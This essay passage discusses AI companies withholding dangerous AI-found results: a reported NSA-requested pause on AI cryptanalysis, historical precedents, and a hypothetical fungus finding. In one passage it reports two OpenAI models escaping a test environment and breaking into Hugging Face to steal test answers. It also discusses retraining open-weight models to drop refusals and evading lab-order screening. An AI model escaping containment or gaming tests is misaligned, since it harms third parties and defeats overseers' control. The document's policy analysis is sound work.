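In the joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI announced no pause in their research. They defended testing their models' code-breaking abilities, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. But reporters had already begun to describe a pause. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) gives the order in which the reports appeared. The most detailed was a Reuters story, which Geo News also ran as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026).

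| Date | Who | What they reported about a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November | The Information | OpenAI had recently paused work that might lead to cryptographic breakthroughs |
| 3 December | The New York Times | OpenAI and Anthropic had paused at the NSA's request |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI | Nothing |
| 6 December | VandeHei, for Axios | The administration had asked the companies to pause, but it was unclear whether all of them had |
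| 6 December | Reuters, in Geo News | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request, according to two anonymous sources |

Reuters' sources said that Google had slowed its cryptography research almost to a stop in November, and one said that Anthropic had been on hold since October. They also described rules that the NSA was considering and had shared with the companies. The rules might require people in the AI industry to have American security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, and might give the NSA a first look at any significant code-breaking result. The agency was also considering limits on how far paying customers could use AI to search for weaknesses.

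Reuters' two sources agree, and another newspaper had already reported the request, so the evidence is fairly good. But the NSA, Anthropic and Google did not answer Reuters' questions, and OpenAI referred the reporter to the joint statement. Commentators soon dropped these qualifications. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, writes that Reuters "confirms" the pause at all three companies. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, writes that the NSA has "already shut down" the research, although Reuters' sources described a request.

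Anthropic's publication of its lattice findings on 30 November may be consistent with a pause that began in October. The company could have done the research earlier, and pausing experiments does not prevent the publication of finished work.

VandeHei gives the fullest account of why officials were worried. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the government that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

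### Whether stopping the research would help

A pause in research is a strange response to dangerous information, because looking for a weakness in a cipher harms no one, just as measuring neutrons harmed no one in 1939. Pausing cryptographic research makes more sense if the companies can't keep their results safe, since a thief can't steal an attack that nobody has worked out. Fear of Chinese theft is therefore the strongest reason for a pause.

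Mowshowitz doubts it is strong enough. A thief could steal the AI models themselves and use them to look for weaknesses, and the models keep improving during the pause. The companies had also put only a tiny share of their effort into breaking encryption, so a capable thief might catch up quickly.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts some secrecy but opposes slowing legitimate research. Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, thinks researchers should disclose dangerous findings carefully, especially when people need time to assess the consequences and protect themselves. But she argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI companies, so slowing research would leave potential adversaries free to make the same discoveries.

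Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as *Fortune* disclosed beside her article. This gives her a reason to want people to buy more cryptography, but it less obviously biases her towards letting AI companies attack it. The computer scientist Matt Blaze, who in the 1990s exposed a flaw in an encryption system that the US government was promoting, took a similar view without sharing her warmth towards the AI industry. Blaze (2026) called it "cursed" but defended Anthropic's search for disruptive discoveries, writing, "We can't declare a moratorium on breaking ciphers."

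A pause could also leave the replacement cryptography less thoroughly tested. The government is telling everyone to move quickly to post-quantum standards, several of which rely on lattices. Anthropic's published work did not break those standards, but the company wrote that it lowered its "long-term confidence in structured lattices". If AI can find serious problems with the new standards, it would be much better to learn this before most of the world adopts them. A pause on only attacks against older systems would reduce this risk somewhat, but a method that works on one system may help with another.

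OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged this overlap in a podcast released on 6 December. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, Altman said that designers of new algorithms still have to look for attacks, and that those attacks can probably be applied to older algorithms in many ways. But he thought the government was right to take charge, because cryptography was a "huge national security issue" and somebody had to decide the order of events, including "who sees what when". Altman and Goldwasser both see a need for the research, but he would let the government decide who does it and under what conditions, while she emphasises open inquiry and independent review.

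Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign AI companies could freely do what American ones could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. Mowshowitz replies that governments can largely ban this kind of mathematics in practice. The two claims are partly compatible, since the US government can probably stop three American companies from working on a problem but has much less influence over a laboratory in China.

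The disagreement then depends largely on how long others would take to catch up. A Reuters source mentioned estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones. The investor Nic Carter, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects openly available Chinese models to make the same discoveries six to nine months after American models could have made them. Mowshowitz thinks it would take closer to a year.

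If an American company could have found a further weakness in October 2026, when Anthropic reportedly paused, a Chinese company could find it in January 2027 on the first estimate, between April and July on Carter's, and in October on Mowshowitz's. Anthropic and OpenAI might have protected their own systems by then, but most other organisations probably would not have. Even on the longest estimate, a pause would end well before 2030, the government's original deadline for its most important systems.

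These estimates describe AI models in general, and a lead in cryptography could be longer or shorter. A foreign government may also not want to publish what it finds. Mowshowitz expects that China would use a weakness quietly for spying, since it has little to gain from visibly wrecking the internet. That would be less dramatic than an open attack, but the weakness would be harder to notice and repair.

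Mowshowitz still supports letting the government decide. He thinks a pause could gain a few months to a year or two, which might be worthwhile if the consequences of a break were bad enough. But defenders would not know what was about to break, and a company that resumed work after a long pause might break several things in quick succession. Carter worries that adversaries will make the discoveries instead and not disclose them responsibly.

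The case for secrecy is much stronger for weaknesses the companies have already found. Defenders can start replacing vulnerable systems without knowing the details of an attack, because the agencies have told them what to adopt. Publishing the method would mostly help attackers until the replacement is well under way. The same reasoning does not justify a pause in the search for weaknesses, because nobody can warn the public about a weakness they have chosen not to look for.

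### Guessing the secret from official guidance

Along with its press release, the NSA published guidance telling operators of classified and military networks to find and remove several encryption methods. Matishak and Martin note that the NSA did not call any of these methods broken or weakened, and that none had been approved for use in national security systems. Outsiders still began treating the guidance as a clue.

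Soghoian collects some of the claims that followed within days. The maintainer of a widely used cryptographic library based his conclusion on which methods the guidance flagged, much as Flerov had reasoned from missing papers in 1942. A prominent security writer passed on what he had heard from a source he considered reliable. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the advisories and called the migration a strategic priority rather than an emergency.

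Some of these claims may be right, and the companies' secrecy would then protect less than it appears to. False claims may lead organisations to rush to replace the wrong things first. Soghoian worries about an upgrade as large as the one before 2000, when programmers had to fix how computers stored dates, but without the years of planning and testing. Hurried changes can take important systems down. According to Geo News, the government's announcement caused a sharp fall in the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography.

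The NSA could not easily have avoided this. To protect anyone, it had to tell operators what to replace, and any useful instruction narrows down what the problem could be. It could hide the problem by listing sound methods alongside weak ones, but operators would then spend time and money replacing things that work. It could also wait until more organisations had migrated, but without a warning they would have less reason to hurry. VandeHei reports that the warning came sooner than even the companies had expected.

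The guidance also left ordinary users in an odd position. Soghoian considers the NSA the most useful source of technical information about the discoveries, but says much of the field regards the agency as malicious. In a short statement on 3 December, NIST, which sets civilian cryptographic standards, expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards and promised an earlier date for retiring older ones. But it named no algorithms, and Soghoian thinks its reassurance concerned Anthropic's published research rather than the private disclosures.

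### How voluntary it was

Reuters could not determine whether the NSA's proposals would become formal requirements, how the government would impose them or which agency would enforce them. As far as the public knows, a company could have refused to pause without breaking any law, and in that sense the restraint was voluntary. The companies also seem to have reported their discoveries without anyone ordering them to.

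But the companies had strong reasons to please the officials who were asking. VandeHei writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He describes this as "like a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of how the government has handled the encryption problem. A company that needs officials to accept its next model will find it hard to refuse a request about its research, much as a physicist with a government contract in 1941 would have found it hard to ignore Breit.

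The companies also had their own reasons for secrecy. They use the vulnerable cryptography themselves, and the public would blame them if criminals used one of their methods to rob a bank. Since secrecy suited both them and the government, their decision to withhold the findings is weak evidence that they would do the same when it hurt their interests. A pause is a better test because it sets back their work. One of Reuters' two sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months of work, and both described frustration among AI researchers and cryptographers.

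The joint statement also shows signs of disagreement. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they had emphasised to the government "the need to move responsibly and quickly". They also cited Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries, which suggests they were not happy with a pause. Altman praised the government's role the next day, but he could want officials to make the decision and still hope they let the research continue.

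### Who could question the decision

Outside cryptographers saw the lattice findings before publication and then commented on them publicly. Their opinion was valuable because, as Knodel explains, a correct mathematical proof does not establish that a real system is in danger. Nobody has published a similar assessment of the withheld weaknesses, so readers have to rely on the companies that found them and the agencies handling them.

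Most experts who are free to speak don't know what the discoveries are, but some outsiders know more. The head of Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, said his company had received a briefing. Soghoian understands that the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy and could lose access to information about the biggest event in their field if they spoke publicly. An expert among them who thinks the companies are withholding too much therefore has to choose between objecting in public and staying informed.

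The NSA is also a poor choice of sole judge because it breaks codes as well as protecting them. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about these weaknesses, a question only people with access to classified information can answer. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, supports the suspicion by citing documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, which revealed that the NSA had secretly influenced a NIST standard for generating cryptographic keys in order to weaken it. NIST later withdrew the method.

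This history doesn't show that the NSA is acting badly now. The agency pushed the public to abandon the vulnerable systems sooner than expected, which would be surprising if it mainly wanted to keep reading people's messages. But outsiders cannot tell whether it is also asking companies to keep quiet about other weaknesses it finds useful. Seeing every significant result first would give it more opportunities to make such requests, and nobody has reported a right of appeal like the one authors had under the 1981 prior-review scheme.

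People outside the United States have even less say. They rely on much of the same cryptography, but in their statement Anthropic and OpenAI mentioned reporting the weaknesses only to the American government. A clearance requirement could also exclude many of the companies' foreign experts from the research. One of Reuters' sources said the government might classify the work of some foreign cryptographers and then forbid them to read it.

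## Could scientists' self-governance cover what an AI system finds?

In a 2008 essay in *Nature*, Paul Berg wrote that most recombinant DNA researchers had worked in public institutions, so they could meet and voice their opinions. He thought this was partly why biologists had been able to act together in 1975. Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics* extends his argument to AI, where most scientists work for private companies and secrecy comes naturally.

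Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, suggested that closer ties between universities and industry made it harder to maintain openness and trust. Berg later told Grace that when research raises concerns, publicly funded scientists should find common cause with the public before commercial interests become involved. Commercial interests are already involved in the leading AI models, so it is too late to do this for them.

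Scientists who work for private companies can still exercise restraint. Grace reports that companies followed the recombinant DNA guidelines more rigorously than most universities did, because they had strong incentives to comply and more money to spend on safety. But those guidelines let a company do its research and sell the results if it took precautions, whereas a company that withholds a finding may have nothing to sell.

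### A few companies and a great many users

An agreement among AI companies would need very few members. In 1939 Szilard had to reach every laboratory that could detect neutrons, whereas in late 2026 the US government reportedly asked only three companies to pause their cryptographic research. Each company also controls its models centrally and can shut them off, which nobody could have done to the physicists who knew how to measure neutrons. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the test. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model and restricted researchers' access to it.

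The same incident shows how central control can fail, since a company can hardly withhold a finding if it doesn't know what its models have been doing. Hugging Face detected and contained the break-in days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own testing.

As capable models spread, more people also become able to make a finding that someone else has withheld. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are closing the gap with American ones. If one company withholds a finding and three others each have a 10 per cent chance a year of making it, the finding stays secret for a little over three years on average. If a similar model then becomes public and 10,000 scientists use it, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of making the finding, the average falls to about five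 weeks.

Users of the same model are not really independent, because it tends to give similar answers to the same question. Rediscovery may then depend less on a scientist's talent than on whether anyone thinks to ask. If the question is obscure, the finding could stay secret for years, but only until the question became common.

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), a paper on AI systems that do research by themselves, recommends controlling access through computing power, because algorithms and data are easy to copy. This control works only while a dangerous finding needs a lot of computing power. Anthropic's attack on the HAWK signature scheme cost about $100,000, which thousands of organisations could afford.

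### More findings than anyone can review

The American biosecurity board took five and a half weeks to consider two papers on bird flu. Suppose a company's models produce 100,000 research results a day, one of them dangerous, and an automatic filter catches nearly all dangerous results but also flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. The filter will flag about 1,000 harmless results a day. If a specialist can review 20 results a day, the company will need about 50 specialists to find one dangerous result a day.

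They may also miss it. *Agentic Economies* warns of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's judgement too much, and suggests letting software settle minor cases so that people can concentrate on the rest. That would leave people fewer cases to review, but somebody would still have to decide which cases are minor.

On the other hand, a company can keep a record of everything its models write. Breit's committee saw only the papers that editors sent, and it could not go back through physicists' notebooks when a new danger emerged. A company could search years of old results for anything a new discovery had made dangerous. This would be a great improvement if people could understand the records, but *Agentic Economies* says the detailed logs of AI systems may become illegible even to specialists.

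### Employees of rival companies

Biologists in 1974 answered to colleagues they knew, and most of them depended on one public funder, the NIH. AI researchers have many peers who work for competitors, and no funder has as much influence over all of them. The best evidence that they can still act together is "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that employees of several frontier labs published on 28 July 2026.

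The signers warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that 1,224 people had signed by the next day, and quotes a rough estimate that the signers made up 9.8 per cent of staff at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google.

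It is impressive that so many people at rival companies agreed on a text. But Nolan points out that they did not ask any company to slow down yet. In this respect the statement resembles the Singer-Söll letter of 1973 more than the 1974 letter, which asked biologists to stop particular experiments.

The statement is also weak evidence that employees would oppose their employers, because OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, Anthropic's chief executive signed it, and OpenAI helped shape the wording, according to Axios. Even so, some people were cautious about signing publicly. *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list made on the first day by akrolsmir (2026), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, lists 267 of the 1,134 signers as anonymous. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes a better test, in which nearly a thousand employees urged their own companies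 to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI use.

Both letters concerned general policies that anyone could discuss. An employee who disagrees with the company's decision to withhold or publish a particular finding can't explain why in an open letter without revealing the finding.

Axios calls the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing ahead whatever the others do. If that is right, trust will not be enough, because a company would gain by speeding up even if it believed its rivals would slow down. The signers wrote that each company was under pressure not to slow down "unilaterally", which also fits a stag hunt, where enough trust would solve the problem. Either way, the companies need a way to check on one another. Nolan reports that they want neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same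 rules.

Competing companies also face a legal obstacle that the biologists did not. Geoff Penington, who signed the statement at OpenAI, warned that a coordinated slowdown would raise antitrust problems, since the law restricts agreements between competitors. Even so, in a September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs to agree immediately on a framework for pacing AI.

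*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, calls for developers to pause together when tests find dangerous capabilities in a model. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93 per cent of whom agreed that labs should pause development if they detected "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". Experts could all agree with that statement while disagreeing about what counts as "sufficiently" dangerous. A dangerous finding by an AI system could trigger the same kind of pause, but the companies would have to agree on the threshold beforehand.

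### The researcher, the company and the model

When an AI system makes a dangerous finding, there are three points at which somebody or something could hold it back:

| Decision-maker | What it could withhold | To whom it would answer |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher who reads the output | A paper, a report or a warning, though the company may still have the output | Managers, and outside colleagues only if they hear about it |
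| The company | The result, the method or access to the model | Owners, customers and governments |
| The model | An answer, or part of one | Nobody directly; its developer can retrain it or switch it off |

Researchers have already withheld papers written by AI. The AI Scientist is a system that carries out machine-learning research from the first idea to the finished paper. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) explains that the system's developers decided in advance to withdraw all its submissions after peer review, however well they did. They did this to avoid setting a precedent for publishing fully automated research before scientists had agreed on norms for it, not because the papers were dangerous. They gave up little, because they could still publish a paper about the system.

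Journals can't be relied on to catch a dangerous finding that a researcher lets through. According to *Closing the empirical loop* (2025), fully autonomous research is not currently eligible for standard peer review. This exclusion protects reviewers' time, but an AI-generated finding may never reach an editor like those who wrote to Breit, since a researcher can post it online instead. If people get around the rule by adding their names to work they barely checked, an editor will see the paper, but nobody will have taken real responsibility for it.

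Researchers are also poor judges of how safe their own work is. Grace reports that Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that scientists thought their own experiments were safe while agreeing that other people's might not be. Even Robert Pollack, who had telephoned Berg to object to the tumour-virus experiment, said he would probably have rationalised away his concerns if they had affected his own research. Someone whose salary and shares depend on a result has at least as much reason to rationalise away concerns about it.

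The company is therefore a better place to make the decision, if outsiders can examine how it decides. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) counts publication norms among the tools for governing AI research, but finds that many AI safety practices do not yet suit scientific systems. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a more specific procedure, in which a committee would judge each request to withhold a finding. The procedure would include a named outside reviewer, a public log of decisions, a date for reconsidering each decision and a right of appeal, none of which were part of Szilard's 1939 telegram.

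The code would be voluntary, and a company that adopted it alone would take on burdens that its competitors avoided. Outside checking is also far from routine. In a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, Navaie found none that cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample was small and only one person assessed it, but if independent checks were common, at least one of the papers would probably have mentioned one.

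An AI model gains nothing from announcing a discovery first, which removes one of the pressures that worked against secrecy in 1939, though its developer still gains customers and prestige. But the sanctions that restrain scientists do not work on the model either, because it has no grant, job or reputation to lose. *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026) records a discussion in which editors agreed that AI systems cannot take on an author's responsibilities and that human authors remain accountable. Human authors should also be accountable for what a system leaves out.

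### When a model refuses

A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, or to report a worrying result to the company instead of giving it to the user. The safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI promised against new cryptographic attacks have the same purpose. Because the developer chose the rule before anyone asked the question, a refusal is the company's decision to withhold rather than the model's own restraint, and the company should have to explain it.

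Refusals are a powerful way to enforce an agreement because a developer can change how every copy of its model responds, whereas Berg's committee had to persuade thousands of biologists. But a mistake also affects every copy. A model that refuses all questions about a weak cipher will turn away both a thief and a bank trying to replace the cipher. A refusal can also be a clue, since a user who gets help with nine related questions but not the tenth has learned where to look. And anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can retrain it to answer.

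Such rules mostly cover dangers the developer anticipated. Sometimes only the model will detect a hazard, because it can connect results from fields that no single person follows. For example, a system given both Turner's withheld paper and the Berkeley letter of 1940 might have found the connection that McMillan and Abelson missed.

Developers would be unwise to train a model to leave out a result that seems dangerous and tell nobody. No one else could check whether the danger was real, and the developer would struggle to distinguish a model that hid results to protect people from one that hid them for some other purpose. It would be much safer for the model to flag the result to a few people with the authority to decide what to do with it, who could be asked to explain their decision.

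Those people may be unable to judge what they receive. Even the attack on weakened AES took researchers much longer to check than it took the model to find. Recipients could ask a second model to assess the finding, but a model with similar training may make the same mistake.

There is a good case for withholding a result temporarily while people work out what it means, because publication cannot be undone. But the most original results would be delayed longest, and some of them might be cures. A deadline would help, especially if the company needed an outside reviewer's agreement to extend it.

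### A fungus found overnight

Suppose a company uses hundreds of copies of its best model to look for wheat that resists a common fungal disease. Overnight, one copy predicts that a small genetic change in the fungus would let it overcome the resistance in most of the wheat that farmers grow. As it was trained to do, the copy sends the details to a small safety team and tells the project's researchers only that it has done so.

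Nobody on the safety team studies plant diseases, so the team consults an outside specialist. The specialist finds the prediction plausible but can't be sure without making the altered fungus, which the team wants to avoid. Breeding new wheat and getting it to farmers could take ten years, so breeders need to hear something soon.

If the company followed Szilard's 1939 scheme, it would ask its rivals to withhold the same result and share the details only with chosen laboratories. It would have few rivals to ask, and it could protect its claim to priority better than Szilard could. *Agentic Economies* suggests recording a cryptographic hash of an AI system's work, a short code that anyone can check against the full document but no one can use to reconstruct it. The company could publish the hash at once and prove years later that it had the result first.

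The scheme would run into trouble with the first message. Szilard could tell Joliot what he feared because Joliot still had to do an experiment. A rival company that learns the subject can ask its own model and may have the answer the next day. Even if the company kept quiet, more people would know the secret and could leak it. A message too vague to help the rival find the result would probably also be too vague for the rival to know what to withhold.

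A committee like Breit's would do better at this stage. If all the companies sent it their flagged results, its specialists could notice when two results that looked harmless separately were dangerous together. But it could not stop a student who got the same answer from an open-weight model and posted it online.

The committee would have more influence over anyone who tried to make the fungus. That person might need a company that makes DNA or runs an automated laboratory, and such companies could act as a checkpoint, as journal editors did in 1940. *Agentic Economies* proposes that an independent AI system screen laboratory orders and hold suspicious ones until people review them. It also warns that attackers could learn to fool the screening, or avoid it by using desktop DNA printers.

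The companies could instead pause a class of work, as Berg's committee did in 1974. They could apply the pause to every copy of their models within days, and users would have to get around the safeguards to break it. Describing the class would be the hard part. Berg told Discover that the biologists' concerns included putting toxin genes into bacteria that live in people, where the danger is fairly obvious beforehand. The wheat project, by contrast, was looking for a way to protect crops. A pause that allowed that search would not have prevented the dangerous result, and a broader one would have stopped research that farmers need.

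The company could reasonably tell plant-health authorities and a few breeders which kind of resistance is at risk, withhold the exact genetic change, and set a date to reconsider. It could also estimate how easily others would find the same change, which the physicists of 1939 had no good way to do. It could run publicly available models on its own computers and ask them the original question many times. If one attempt in 50 produced the dangerous result, anyone who tried 50 times would have about a 64 per cent chance of getting it. The exact change would then hardly be worth guarding, and the company should concentrate on helping breeders. If thousands of attempts failed, secrecy might give the breeders a useful head start, at least until somebody released a better model.
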